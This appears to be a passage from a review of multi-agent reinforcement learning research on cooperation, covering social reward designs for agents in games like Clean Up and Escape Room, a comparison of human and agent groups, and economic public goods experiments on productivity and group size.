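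The simplest way for agents to reward each other is gifting, in which an agent can hand over part of its own reward. Yang and colleagues' agents also learn how much to give for which actions. In their two-player Escape Room, one player loses 1 point by pulling a lever so that the other can gain 10 by going through a door. Any transfer between 1 and 10 points leaves both players better off. If the door were worth only 1.5 points, the transfer would have to fall between 1 and 1.5. High productivity therefore gives a learner more room for error in setting the transfer. The designer sets the values of the lever and the door, and the agents learn the rest without any built-in tolerance for losses.

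With internalised approval, by contrast, the designer chooses what the caregiver approves of, and how well the learner picks it up depends on the amount of training, as Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's loop-walking learner showed. Their experiments had one learner at a time, so they don't show whether a group of such agents would keep a river clean.

### Agents that learn how much to share

Agents can also adjust their own weights as they learn. In Tilbury and Radke (2025), in *Dynamic Reward Sharing to Enhance Learning in the Context of Multiagent Teams*, six agents play Clean Up in three teams of two. Each agent contains two learners. One plays the game, and every 96 episodes the other chooses three fractions that add up to one: ψ, which the agent keeps, φ, which goes into a pot for its team, and ω, which goes into a pot for all six. Each pot then pays its members in proportion to the fractions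 they committed:

reward of agent i = ψ_i × own reward + (φ_i / team's total φ) × team pot + (ω_i / everyone's total ω) × common pot

Under this rule, an agent that commits a fraction ω to the common pot gives up ω times its own reward and gets back ω times the average reward of the contributors, weighted by how much each committed. If behaviour stays the same, sharing therefore raises the reward of an agent that earns less than that average, such as a cleaner, and lowers the reward of one that earns more. Since the second learner is trained to raise the agent's own reward after sharing, a large ω may just mean that the agent earns little, so it would be wrong to read the learned fractions as levels of altruism.

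Agents that started by sharing everything and then adjusted the fraction they shared earned 34.2% more than agents that kept sharing everything. This figure, often the headline result, does not compare the adjusting agents with selfish ones. A third group, which always shared everything within its teams and nothing outside them, earned slightly more than the adjusting agents, but its earnings were less evenly distributed.

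Full sharing did worse, again because of a problem with learning. In principle, an agent that values everyone's reward as much as its own should always cooperate when cooperation raises the total. But when six agents share one reward, each agent's reward also depends on what the other five do, so it struggles to tell whether its own cleaning helped. Hughes and colleagues note that this problem gets worse as groups grow. Cost tolerance can thus be too high for a learner even in a game where the algebra sets no upper limit.

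Tilbury and Radke then froze the learned fractions and gave them to new, untrained agents. These agents earned the highest average reward in the study, slightly more than the team-sharing group, and divided it much more equally. The fractions were therefore useful to agents other than those that had learned them. But the new agents played the same game in the same three teams and trained together, so the test does not cover a new game or unfamiliar partners.

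### Altruism and fairness in one formula

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, separate two motives that other designs tend to mix. The paper appeared online in July 2026 with a 2022 conference header, and its comparisons are with methods from before 2022. For two players, the reward is

u = (a × R_self^ρ + (1 − a) × R_other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

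where each R is the reward still to come, a is the weight on the agent's own, and ρ controls the taste for equality. At ρ = 1 the formula is an ordinary weighted sum, and lower values make unequal outcomes less attractive.

After a search, Wei and colleagues used a = 0.3 in both games, so their agents count a partner's points more than twice as heavily as their own. They chose ρ separately for each game, 0.2 for Clean Up and 0.6 for Harvest, which gives the agents quite different preferences. If 100 points are available, both agents value an even split at 50. The Clean Up agent values giving its partner all 100 points at only about 17, so it much prefers to split them, while the Harvest agent values the same gift at about 55 and would rather give all the points away than split them evenly.

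The main Clean Up experiment used pairs of agents and a cleaning tool that failed half the time. The table shows the group's reward per step and the number of runs, out of ten, in which both agents cleaned at least 50 times per episode.

| Reward | Group reward per step | Runs in which both cleaned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own reward only | 0.12 | 0 |
| Average of both agents' rewards | 0.18 | 0 |
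| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 2 |
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 9 |

In Harvest, agents with the combined reward earned 0.72 points per step, compared with 0.49 for selfish agents. But each method had only one random seed there, and results in these games can vary a lot between seeds.

Unlike most work of this kind, the study varied each weight while holding the other fixed. In Clean Up, lowering a from 0.9 to 0.1 made the agents clean more. It also spread the work more evenly, but when a was very small, the agents divided both work and rewards very unequally. Lowering ρ from 1 to −0.2 hardly changed how much the agents cleaned, but it made them share the work and the apples more equally. So in this game, altruism determined how much work the pair did, while fairness mainly affected how they divided it. In Harvest, where rewards were fairly equal anyway, altruism again had the larger effect,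 and changing ρ from 1 to −1 in groups of five made no significant difference.

Wei and colleagues also ran Clean Up with a tool that always worked, a rare test of how productivity affects cleaning. Both agents cleaned regularly in six of ten runs, compared with nine of ten when the tool often failed. This is weak evidence that people would share work more readily when it is less effective, because the criterion counts attempts to clean, and an agent with an unreliable tool needs about twice as many attempts to remove the same waste. With only ten runs in each condition, chance could also explain the difference.

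### Estimating how the others are doing

The agents that Mohamed and colleagues described in October 2026 do not need to see what the others earn. Each agent first learns a model of its own reward, a function f that predicts the reward from what it saw, what it did and what it saw next. It then applies f to the other agents' experiences:

estimated reward of agent j = f_i(what j saw, what j did, what j saw next)

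The agent in effect estimates what it would have earned in j's place. It adds these estimates to running totals that fade over time, then uses the totals to calculate an ordinary social reward, such as benevolence or inequity aversion. A look-ahead can also credit each agent with the rewards it is likely to earn soon, so that an agent that has just cleaned the river isn't counted as badly off when apples are about to grow.

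The estimates can change the reward itself, as in the earlier designs, or change only how strongly the agent reinforces each action. In the second version, the agent reinforces an action more strongly if the others' situations then turned out better than expected.

The results for five agents in Clean Up show why it matters who gets the apples as well as how many there are.

| Social reward | Source of others' rewards | Group total per episode | Poorest agent |
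| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 248 | 5 |
| Benevolence | true rewards | 1,530 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion | true rewards | 964 | 96 |
| Benevolence, changing only how actions are reinforced | estimates | 1,286 | 83 |
| Inequity aversion with look-ahead | estimates | 1,353 | 251 |

Benevolent agents with access to the true rewards produced the most apples, but two of them did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest ate nothing. Inequity-averse agents with estimates and a look-ahead produced about 12% fewer apples but shared the apples and the work almost equally. They also did better than inequity-averse agents that knew the true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues suspect, but have not directly tested, that an agent with the true rewards overreacts to short-term gaps. When such an agent had a strong dislike of being ahead, it stopped eating altogether.

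Results were less encouraging in Harvest, which had seven agents. Selfish agents collected a total of 211 points and benevolent agents with estimates collected 416. Benevolent agents with true rewards collected 657, but one agent took about 560 of those. A control that only rescaled each agent's own reward, ignoring everyone else, reached 302 and left its poorest agent better off than any of the social rewards did. Some of the improvement over selfish agents may therefore come from a change in the size of the reward, which can affect learning without any social motive. The uncertainty ranges for 302 and 416 overlap, so there is only modest evidence that benevolence based on estimates did more than rescaling.

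Limiting agents' view to 15 by 15 squares reversed the ranking in Clean Up. The inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead earned nothing, while the benevolent agents that changed only how they reinforced actions still collected about 1,280 apples. The estimates of past rewards remained accurate, but the look-ahead failed because an agent had to judge another's prospects from a part of the map it did not know from that position. Adding the look-ahead to agents with true rewards also ruined their cooperation.

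Agents also had difficulty taking turns at a task that lowered their own reward. In a five-player Escape Room, three agents must pull the lever for the other two to leave, and the same three pulled it in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a record of everyone's estimated past returns and reduced the value of further gains for agents that had been ahead. All five then sometimes pulled the lever and sometimes left, but the group earned about a quarter less than the maximum. The agents had no way to agree whose turn it was, and exactly three pulled the lever at the first step only 18% of the time, as often as if each had chosen independently.

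The method brings simulations closer to human conditions, since people also judge how others are doing from what they can observe. But it still gives each learner a complete record of what every other agent saw and did during training. More importantly, the method assumes that others value events the same way the agent does.

### Agents that differ

Mohamed and colleagues tested this assumption by making apples worth 2 points instead of 1 for two of the five agents in Clean Up. Their agents still divided the returns more evenly than agents with the true rewards. But the two agents that earned more per apple did not eat more of them in any group, even in groups that could see the difference.

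When agents differ, a fairness motive can also lead them to defect. In one of Demir and colleagues' experiments, ten agents share an orchard in which each apple is worth 1.5 points to half of them and 0.5 to the rest. Under ordinary inequity aversion, the low earners fell so far behind that they stopped moving. Under social value orientation, the low earners used their beams mainly on the high earners, who had done nothing uncooperative, because putting them out of play for 25 steps at a time narrowed the gap.

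Demir and colleagues' remedy is to place each agent's running total on a scale from its own lowest to its own highest value so far:

adjusted total = (total − lowest so far) / (highest so far − lowest so far)

They also multiply the social penalty by a factor for each agent, so that agents with more influence over the game have a stronger incentive to cooperate. An agent can learn others' adjusted totals from the agents in view, which also pass on reports about those out of view. With these changes, agents learned to cooperate faster and the low earners stopped singling out the high earners. However, an agent that others have exploited from the start has never had a good period, so the rescaling can make it appear to be doing well when its actual reward is low.

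People in a group usually differ in skill and in what they want from the game, and these differences can cause resentment. A simulation with five identical agents leaves this out, so a reward that increases cooperation there may reduce it in a mixed group.

### Who sets the numbers

In most of these studies, the researchers fixed how productive cooperation was and searched for a social reward that worked.

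| Study | Cost-tolerance terms | How they were set | Changes in productivity or payoffs within a game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hughes and colleagues, 2018 | weights on being behind and ahead | researchers' search | none |
| Wang and colleagues | weights in the reward network | evolution, separately in each game | none |
| Tilbury and Radke | fractions kept and shared | each agent, during training | none |
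| Wei and colleagues | a and ρ | researchers' search, with a different ρ in each game | cleaning tool always works or fails half the time |
| Mohamed and colleagues | weights on benevolence and inequality | researchers' search for each game and group size | apples worth twice as much to some agents |
| Demir and colleagues | usual weights times a factor for each agent | researchers, with the factor chosen for the environment | apples and coins worth more to some agents |

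These simulations can involve considerable tuning. Mohamed and colleagues tried 108 settings for Clean Up with five agents and 132 each with three and seven. For inequity-averse agents with true rewards, the selected weight on being ahead was 0.03 in Clean Up with three or seven agents and 1 in Escape Room with five. The length of the games probably explains part of this 33-fold difference, since a lead can build up over 1,000 steps in Clean Up but only five in Escape Room. The selected weight on being behind was zero in both games, compared with 5 in the 2018 search.

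Even within one game, a design that works for one group size may fail for another. In Escape Room, seven of 16 variants based on estimated rewards reached at least 90% of the maximum with two agents, but only two did so with seven or more agents. One of the best designs for small groups, benevolence that changes how agents reinforce their actions, reached 69% of the maximum with ten agents and 0% with twelve. This design averages over the other agents, so each action's effect on any one of them counts for less as the group grows.

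Mohamed and colleagues chose settings using three random seeds and reported the outcome on eight others to guard against lucky results. This is good practice, and it supports the claim that the chosen setting works reliably in that game. But this procedure doesn't show whether the setting would still work if apples grew half as fast. Testing changes of that kind would distinguish a model of behaviour from one fitted to a single example.

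Tuning on the outcome is reasonable for an engineer who wants agents to cooperate, but it causes a problem for using the simulation to predict what people will do. If researchers try a hundred settings and keep the one that produces the most apples, they have shown that some social reward can solve the game. This gives no reason to expect that people have that reward at that strength. To make a forecast, researchers would estimate people's weights in one game, keep them fixed, and predict what the same people do in another game or at another level of productivity. The reputation reward that Hughes, Zhu and colleagues fitted for their 2025 study raises the same issue.

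### Unfamiliar partners

Most of these scores come from agents playing with the partners they trained with. In Mohamed and colleagues' experiments, the same agents play together in all 5,000 episodes (five million steps) of Clean Up. Such a group can settle into roles that work only among its own members. For example, if five groups each split into eaters and cleaners, a new group made up of one eater from each would run out of food because none of them would clean.

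*Melting Pot 2.0* offers a way to detect this. Agapiou and colleagues separate each test into a "substrate", meaning the map and rules, and a "background population" of bots that the trained agents have never met. A test then has three steps:

1. Researchers train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like and by any method, without access to the bots.
2. The test fills some of the player slots with the trained agents and the rest with bots. The agents get no chance to retrain.
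3. The score is the average return of the trained agents, leaving out what the bots earn.

When the trained agents are in the majority, the test measures whether their way of cooperating still works with a few unfamiliar agents present. When they are in the minority, it often measures whether they can recognise and adopt the other agents' conventions. The collection contains more than 50 substrates and more than 250 tests, so it is much harder to succeed with a habit that suits only one group. In the benchmark experiments, each agent trained for a billion steps. The program could pick the same agent for several slots, so an agent might be tested alongside copies of itself.

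An agent that passes has shown that it can handle unfamiliar bots of the kinds the testers thought to build. This is a better test than pairing it with its training partners, but people differ from the bots in ways that affect cooperation. Someone who cleans the river for a few minutes while others eat may get annoyed and stop, or may keep cleaning in the hope that the others will take a turn. People also start with little or no practice. A beginner who wanders away from the river may be lost, but an agent that has only met competent players could treat this as a refusal to help.

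Scoring is another difficulty, because even the secondary scores that Agapiou and colleagues suggest, the bots' average return and how equally the bots share it, could miss harm to people. A bot's return fully measures how well the bot did, because the designer defined it that way, but a human player's points leave out boredom, irritation and any pleasure in helping, all of which can affect whether that person cleans the river again.

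## People and agents compared in the same cleaning game

To see whether people would keep the river clean in Clean Up, researchers at DeepMind recruited 120 people to play the game and compared their groups with groups of trained agents. McKee, Hughes and colleagues first described the experiment in *Deep reinforcement learning models the emergent dynamics of human cooperation* (2021), and Hughes and colleagues described it again in 2025. Both papers use the same human data, so the second is not a replication. Because people and agents never played together, the experiment is evidence about whether agents' behavior predicts people's, but not about how people cooperate with agents as partners.

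The researchers chose a social reward that depends on what people know about each other, because they could change that knowledge. They could not give people a new motive for an hour, as a programmer can with an agent.

### The two conditions

The participants came from University College London's psychology participant pool and were 21.5 years old on average. They first completed six tutorials on moving, eating apples, cleaning and fining. The tutorials called the pollution "dirt" to avoid prompting environmental concerns. The participants then played in groups of five for 14 episodes of about two minutes each, seven in an identifiable condition and seven in an anonymous one. Half of the 24 groups started with the anonymous condition. Participants were paid £15 plus half a penny per apple, and earned about £31 in total on average.

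In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and five bars on the screen showed how much each player had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other four players all looked alike and each person saw only their own bar. The experiment therefore changed both whether people could recognise each other and whether they could see how much the others were cleaning, so it cannot separate the two effects. Someone who likes to match what others do would find the bars useful even if they didn't care about reputation.

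Afterwards, 94% of participants reported paying attention to the five bars, and 33% to the single bar. On a seven-point scale, their average concern about what others thought of their cleaning was 4.03 in the identifiable condition and 1.82 in the anonymous one. People felt watched, which supports the reputation explanation. The support would be stronger if those who felt most watched had also increased their cleaning the most, but the researchers do not report that comparison.

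For the simulation, the researchers trained two populations of 120 agents, one for each condition. The program drew five agents at random from a population for each training episode, so agents could not learn to rely on fixed partners. The researchers then stopped the learning, divided each population into 24 groups of five, and had each group play seven episodes. The 24 groups in each condition shared a training history because they came from the same population. The experiment therefore can't show how much the agents' results would vary if the researchers repeated the training, and in these games they can vary a lot.

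### A penalty for falling behind the group

Each agent's reward is what it earns in the game plus a social reward:

r_i = −α × max(c̄ − c_self, 0) − β × max(c_self − c̄, 0)

Here c_self is how much the agent has recently cleaned, c̄ is the group's average, α is the weight on cleaning less than average, and β is the weight on cleaning more. The researchers gave each agent its own α, between 2.4 and 3.0, and its own β, between 0.16 and 0.20, so that the agents would differ as people do. They do not explain where these ranges come from.

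The program measures recent cleaning with a count for each agent that shrinks by 3% at every step and rises by 1 whenever the agent cleans. Suppose one agent cleans for ten steps in a row while the other four eat apples. Its count reaches about 8.75, so the group average is 1.75. With α = 2.7, each of the four eaters is 1.75 below average and loses 2.7 × 1.75, or about 4.7 points, at that step. The cleaner is 7 above average and, with β = 0.18, loses about 1.3 points. An eater can reduce its penalty by going to clean.

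The researchers base this reward on competitive altruism, the idea that people try to appear more generous than their peers because a generous reputation attracts partners and allies. The formula is less competitive than that, because the social reward is never positive and is highest, at zero, when an agent cleans exactly as much as the average. A group in which nobody cleans therefore receives no penalty, so some agent has to start cleaning for another reason, such as the apples that will grow. The penalty then leads the others to clean too. Inequity aversion works similarly in the public goods game, where equal contributions of any size can be stable.

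It is unclear how strong the penalty was. Hughes and colleagues report that after training it was always small compared with the reward from the game. They conclude that the penalty nudged the agents' learning so that the population discovered cleaning, rather than giving the agents a pure taste for altruism. Taken literally, however, the formula gives large penalties. Each eater in the example loses 4.7 points in a single step, while the average agent in the identifiable condition earned only about 121 points in a whole episode. The program may have scaled the counts down by a factor that the researchers don't mention. They also report a statistical test showing that agents received less social reward than game reward, but a social reward that is never positive would be lower than the agents' game earnings however large the penalties were.

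### What people and agents did

Both people and agents cleaned more and earned more when they were identifiable.

| Group total per episode | Identifiable | Anonymous | Increase with identifiability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People: points earned | 1,227 | 982 | 25% |
| Agents: points earned | 604 | 339 | 78% |
| People: steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | 18% |
| Agents: steps spent cleaning | 422 | 299 | 41% |

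The model correctly predicted that identifiability would increase both earnings and cleaning, but it overestimated the percentage increases. The agents' earnings rose by about three times as large a percentage as people's, and their cleaning by more than twice as large a percentage. The gains in points, 265 for the agents and 245 for people, aren't directly comparable because people played episodes with twice as many steps in a world where apples grew faster. All four increases have p-values below 0.0001, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but this doesn't show that the agents responded much as people did.

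In Clean Up, anonymous groups of people cleaned 85% as much as identifiable groups and earned 80% as much, so Hughes and colleagues overstate their result when they write that anonymity destroys human cooperation. That description fits the agents somewhat better, since their anonymous groups earned 56% as much as identifiable ones.

The researchers did not report results for agents without any social reward in the same test. Such agents usually earn almost nothing in Clean Up when the river starts polluted, but these test episodes began with a clean river and a full orchard, so even a group that never cleaned would have eaten some apples. Their results would show how much the reputation reward improved the forecast, and whether the anonymous agents were still cooperating somewhat or had become free riders.

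### Sharing the work in time or in space

Earlier experiments on reputation mostly used games without time or space, so their results could not be used to predict whether people would take turns at the river or divide it into territories. McKee and colleagues therefore treated this question as the crucial test of their model. They present the agents' behaviour as a set of new predictions, but do not report registering them before seeing the human data.

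| Score | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turn-taking | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Territoriality | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Evenness of cleaning over time | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

Again, every change goes in the same direction for people and agents, but the agents' changes are roughly three to five times as large. The researchers conclude that both groups solved the game by taking turns.

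The turn-taking score is based on the order in which players entered the river to clean. Each entry gets a value based on how many entries other players had made since that player's last one: 1 for none, 0.75 for one, 0.5 for two, 0.25 for three, and 0 for four or more. The score is 1 minus the average value, so it is 0 if one player makes every entry and 1 if all five rotate perfectly.

To interpret scores between these extremes, it helps to know what a group without any system would get. If each entry came from one of the five players at random, the same player would enter twice in a row with probability 0.2, exactly one other entry would come between with probability 0.16, and so on. The expected score in a long episode would be

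1 − (0.2 × 1 + 0.16 × 0.75 + 0.128 × 0.5 + 0.1024 × 0.25) ≈ 0.59

People scored 0.58 when anonymous and 0.62 when identifiable, so they went to the river in a nearly random order. The identifiable agents scored 0.75, which indicates a rotation. A score can also rise slightly because the group divides the cleaning more evenly, even if nobody waits for a turn. The experiment is good evidence that identifiability changed how people organised the work, but only weak evidence that they took turns.

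Groups with higher turn-taking scores earned more. In a statistical analysis, turn-taking accounted for 47% of the agents' gain from identifiability and 29% of people's. But the researchers did not control who took turns, and a group of skilled or attentive players might both share the work well and collect more apples.

The territoriality score depends on how many different players visited each spot in the river. When all five players enter the river, the score equals one divided by the average number of visitors per spot. A score of 0.42 therefore means that an average of about 2.4 people visited each spot, and 0.36 means about 2.8. Groups that clean more probably also move around the river more, so their paths would overlap more even if nobody had a territory. The fall in territoriality is therefore not independent of the increase in cleaning, and it supports the model less than a separate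 successful prediction would.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that players take turns rather than divide the river into territories because turn-taking is easier to learn. When a cleaner leaves the river for the orchard, apples soon become scarce unless another player takes over, so players can learn to go and clean when they see someone leave. Territories are harder to discover because five agents that start by moving at random are very unlikely to stay on five separate stretches of river. People don't start by moving at random, but many video games reward exploring the whole map, which could also keep them from trying territories. This explanation is plausible but untested. A simple test would be to paint boundaries on the river, which should make territories much easier to find.

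### Two versions of the game

People and agents played the same kind of game on maps of the same size, but with different settings.

| Setting | People | Agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest chance of apple regrowth per step | 0.067 | 0.03 |
| Chance of new pollution per step | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Pollution up to which apples grow at the highest rate | 30% of the river | 0% |
| Pollution at which apples stop growing | 60% | 32% |
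| Episode length | 2,000 steps | 1,000 steps |
| Cost of a fine to the player who gives it | 4 points | 1 point |
| Loss to the player who receives it | 40 points | 50 points |

People and agents differ in reaction time, so the researchers had to adapt the settings to give people a comparable dilemma. The game also accepted at most one action from a person every tenth of a second.

The changes made the people's orchard much more tolerant of pollution. With 30% of the river polluted, an apple was about 36 times as likely to grow in a given step in the people's version as in the agents' (0.067 against 0.0019). Between 30% and 60%, removing a given share of the pollution raised the chance of growth about 2.4 times as much for people as for agents. Below 30%, further cleaning did not make the people's apples grow faster, but it delayed the point at which growth would slow.

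Because these settings are productivity terms, the smaller effect of identifiability in people is hard to interpret. Reputation could have motivated people less than it motivated the agents, or a group in the people's version could have had less to gain from extra cleaning because a moderately dirty river was good enough. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. The researchers could have done so by also training agents in the people's version, but they largely kept the agents' settings from earlier simulations. People's slow reactions are a reason not to have them play the agents' version, but agents could still have played the people's version.

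The points also include losses from fines, but the researchers do not report how large these were. Most of people's gain probably came from apples. Across all groups, each additional step of cleaning per person was associated with about 3.7 more apples per person, and people in identifiable groups cleaned for about 12 more steps each. At that rate, the extra cleaning would give the group roughly 218 more apples, close to the observed gain of 245 points.

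Because the settings differed, the researchers checked that both versions were social dilemmas. In the human data, people who cleaned more than their group's average ate about one fewer apple than their companions for each extra step of cleaning, but groups that cleaned more ate more apples. The researchers then used a method that finds the most natural break in the data to separate cooperators, who cleaned for at least 76 steps in an episode, from defectors, who cleaned for fewer.

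| Group | Apples per cooperator | Apples per defector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five cooperators | 372 | – |
| Four cooperators and one defector | not given here | 466 |
| One cooperator and four defectors | 150 | not given here |
| Five defectors | – | 110 |

Only these four averages matter for the definition of a dilemma. Five cooperators did much better than five defectors, and a single defector among cooperators did better still, so people had a reason to free ride. But a lone cooperator ate more than people did in groups where everyone defected. In the terms used earlier, the people's game had greed but no fear, like Chicken. A selfish player who expected nobody else to clean would therefore have eaten more by cleaning, which may help explain why anonymous groups cleaned as much as they did.

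These payoffs come from what people chose to do, so differences in skill may distort them. The cut-off for counting as a "defector" is also close to the average cleaning time, which was about 79 steps for identifiable players and about 67 for anonymous players, so a defector could have cleaned nearly as much as a typical participant.

For the agents, the researchers relied on a 2018 check by Hughes and colleagues, which also found greed without fear. The agents' game was probably a dilemma too, but the 2018 version had different settings for apple growth and pollution.

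### How the model represents anonymity

In the anonymous condition, people did not see the other players' bars. The two papers describe the agents' version of this condition differently. McKee and colleagues write that the program left out cleaning by any agent more than nine squares away. Hughes and colleagues write that it added substantial noise to the data about other agents' cleaning. The results are identical, so both papers appear to describe the same simulation, and anyone repeating it would need to know which description is right.

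The researchers gave anonymous agents some data because people can still keep track of nearby players for a short time, even when everyone looks alike. But the agents also use these data to calculate their social reward. With a limited range, an agent could eat apples with little or no penalty while another cleaned out of range. With noise, an agent could be penalized when it had done its share, or avoid a penalty when it had not. Anonymity in the model therefore weakens both the motive to clean and the information about who is cleaning.

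This makes the main result less surprising. Agents without a working social reward rarely learn to clean, so it is reasonable to expect agents with a garbled one to clean less. How much less depends on the amount of noise or the range, and the researchers did not estimate either from people's behaviour. The simulation shows that a reputation motive of this kind can produce the observed pattern, but the pattern was easy to produce.

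People and agents also reached their behaviour in very different ways. Each agent trained for 100 million steps, equivalent to about 69 days of nonstop play at the speed of the people's game. The anonymous agents had never played in the identifiable condition. The same people played both conditions, for about 14 minutes each, and cleaned more in one than in the other.

The human groups' earnings did not change significantly between the first and last episodes of either condition. With only 12 groups in each comparison, the researchers could easily have missed a modest improvement. Turn-taking and territoriality differed significantly between the first seven episodes and the last seven, which suggests that people adjusted how they shared the work. But there is no sign that they needed long trial and error to learn the value of cleaning, which the tutorials had already explained.

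A penalty that mainly helps agents discover cleaning therefore does not explain why people cooperated. The people seem to have responded to the bars and colours with motives and expectations they already had. A closer comparison would be to train agents in the identifiable condition, then hide the others' contributions and check whether the agents immediately clean less.

The designers also decided what counted as contributing for both people and agents. The agents received a running measure of everyone's cleaning, and the bars showed people the same measure. Outside the laboratory, groups often have to work out what a fair contribution is, and may disagree about it. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that agents could learn norms from each other's punishments, as in the work of Vinitsky and colleagues, while selection between groups removes norms that leave everyone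 worse off.

### Whether another motive would fit as well

Hughes and colleagues accept that other models might fit, and that people may have cooperated for reasons other than reputation, but they argue that existing rival models would not fit. Social rewards such as inequity aversion, or a motive to imitate helpful players, depend on what others earn or do, not who they are, so anonymity should not change their effect.

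The researchers did not test these rivals in the anonymous condition, and their argument also applies to their own formula. The reputation reward depends only on the agent's own cleaning and the group's average, so it would be the same if the other four agents swapped identities. Anonymity reduced the agents' cleaning because the program interfered with the data behind that average. The same interference would probably also reduce cleaning by an agent that imitates others' cleaning. The human results therefore don't yet favour reputation over a simple wish to do as much as everyone else.

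An experiment could test whether people clean mainly because they compare themselves with the group or because they care what others think of them. All players would look alike, as in the anonymous condition, but each person would see the group's average cleaning next to their own. The reputation formula gives the same penalties here as in the identifiable condition, so the model predicts that people would clean about as much as when everyone could see who was cleaning. If they clean mainly because they care what others think, they should clean less than that.

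## Human experiments on productivity and the cost of contributing

People and agents played Clean Up with different settings, so nobody can tell how much of the difference between the two groups came from the settings. A public goods game is easier to control because the experimenter can double what a contribution yields by changing one number in the instructions. The models predict that people will then contribute more, and economists have tested this prediction since the 1980s.

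### Productivity and group size

Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, varied the return on a contribution separately from group size. Groups of four or ten people played repeated rounds with a marginal per-capita return m of 0.3 or 0.75. The table shows their average contributions and the weight w that the threshold formula requires on each other member's payoff.

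| Group size | Return m | Multiplier M | Weight w required | Average contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.78 | 19% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 0.26 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 3.0 | 0.11 | 57% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 0.04 | 59% |

Contributions rise as the required weight falls, in the order the formula predicts. The groups of ten with m = 0.3 contributed far less than the groups of four with m = 0.75, although both have the same multiplier. Isaac and Walker concluded that larger groups do worse when the return to each member falls as the group grows.

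The amounts are harder to accept than the order. If everyone had a fixed w and contributed all or nothing, the first row would mean that 19% of people value a stranger's money at more than three quarters of their own. That much generosity is implausible, so the contributions must partly reflect something else, such as mistakes or hopes about later rounds.

Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, extended the test to groups of up to 100. According to *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, groups of 40 and 100 did better than groups of 4 and 10 when m was 0.3, while size made no significant difference when m was 0.75. These results contradict the common belief that free-riding must get worse as groups grow. They fit the formula reasonably well, since at m = 0.75 even four players need only a small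 w, and adding players can't lower it by much.

Whether larger groups cooperate less depends on whether the benefit of full cooperation grows with the group. *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II* describes an earlier experiment in which larger groups cooperated more in the standard public goods game, where that benefit grows, and less in a many-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where it stays the same. A simulation that adds agents to a river of fixed size is closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

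The return also seems to matter outside the student laboratory. In *Smaller Saami Herding Groups Cooperate More in a Public Goods Experiment*, reindeer herders could donate petrol to their herding group, and the experimenters multiplied the donations by 1.5. Herders gave more in groups with a higher return per member. However, the return was 1.5 divided by the number of herders in the group, which ranged from 14 to 76, so herders in small groups may have given more because they knew each other better.

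Two meta-analyses, which pool results from many experiments, provide evidence that productivity affects how much people contribute. Zelmer's *Linear Public Goods Experiments* (2003) combined 27 studies with a total of 711 groups. People contributed more when contributions earned a higher return, when they could communicate, and when groups kept the same members. Experienced participants contributed less, as did those who were first asked to predict the others' behaviour.

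*Institutions and Cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024) used 2,340 average cooperation rates from experiments with 229,528 people. For the 1,110 rates from public goods games with a known return, its supplement reports a slope of 0.729 in log-odds, the logarithm of the cooperation rate divided by the rate of non-cooperation. This slope predicts that a group contributing 45% of its tokens at m = 0.4 would contribute about 52% at m = 0.8. The confidence interval for the slope corresponds to a rise of between 4 and 11 percentage points. That is a small effect for a doubling of productivity, although the experiments differed in many other ways that could hide a larger one.

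Jin and colleagues also pooled experiments that varied the conflict between individual and group interests within a single study. Cooperation was about half a standard deviation lower when the conflict was stronger. The smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which often happens when weak results go unpublished, so the true average effect may be smaller. Within studies, larger groups cooperated 0.35 standard deviations less than smaller ones. But across public goods games, larger groups cooperated slightly more after accounting for the return, though the evidence for this was marginal. These mixed results would be expected if some experimenters let the return fall as groups grew and others held it fixed.

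### One decision or many

Most of these experiments lasted several rounds. Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024), in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, tested whether people respond to productivity when they decide only once. They recruited members of the British public and Austrian students. Each person belonged to a group of four, made one contribution and learned nothing about the others beforehand. The value of m was 0.4 for some people and 0.8 for others.

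Doubling the return had no detectable effect on contributions. With the same number of tokens to spend, people contributed a share 0.7 percentage points smaller at the higher return (95% confidence interval from 6.4 points smaller to 5.0 points larger). A third condition doubled the return but halved the tokens, so that full cooperation paid the same as before. People in that condition contributed a share 4.7 points larger, but the interval again included zero. People's expectations about the others also hardly changed. An earlier, more complicated experiment with 1,280 people had also found no detectable effect, which surprised the researchers and led them to run this simpler one.

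This is a serious problem for the fixed-weight model. Raising m from 0.4 to 0.8 in a group of four lowered the required w from 0.5 to 0.08, so under the model everybody with a weight between those values should switch from contributing nothing to contributing everything. Either almost nobody has such a weight, or people in a new situation don't choose by weighing costs and benefits this way. The second explanation seems more likely. Average contributions were between 40% and 50% in all conditions, so many people may have regarded about half as a reasonable amount to give.

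Other evidence on single or first decisions conflicts with this result. *How the incentive to contribute affects contributions* (van den Berg, Dewitte and colleagues, 2020) tested many values of m online in groups of three. Contributions in that experiment rose from below 40% of the tokens to almost 70% as m went from 0.4 to 0.7, with a similar pattern in the first round alone, according to the working version of *No response to changes in marginal incentives in one-shot public good experiments* (Struwe and colleagues, 2023). Participants played repeatedly with changing partners, and Struwe and colleagues suggest that the prospect of more rounds can affect even the first. They also cite two one-time Prisoner's Dilemma experiments in which people responded strongly to higher benefits. People may find it easier to see the benefit of cooperating when they have only two options.

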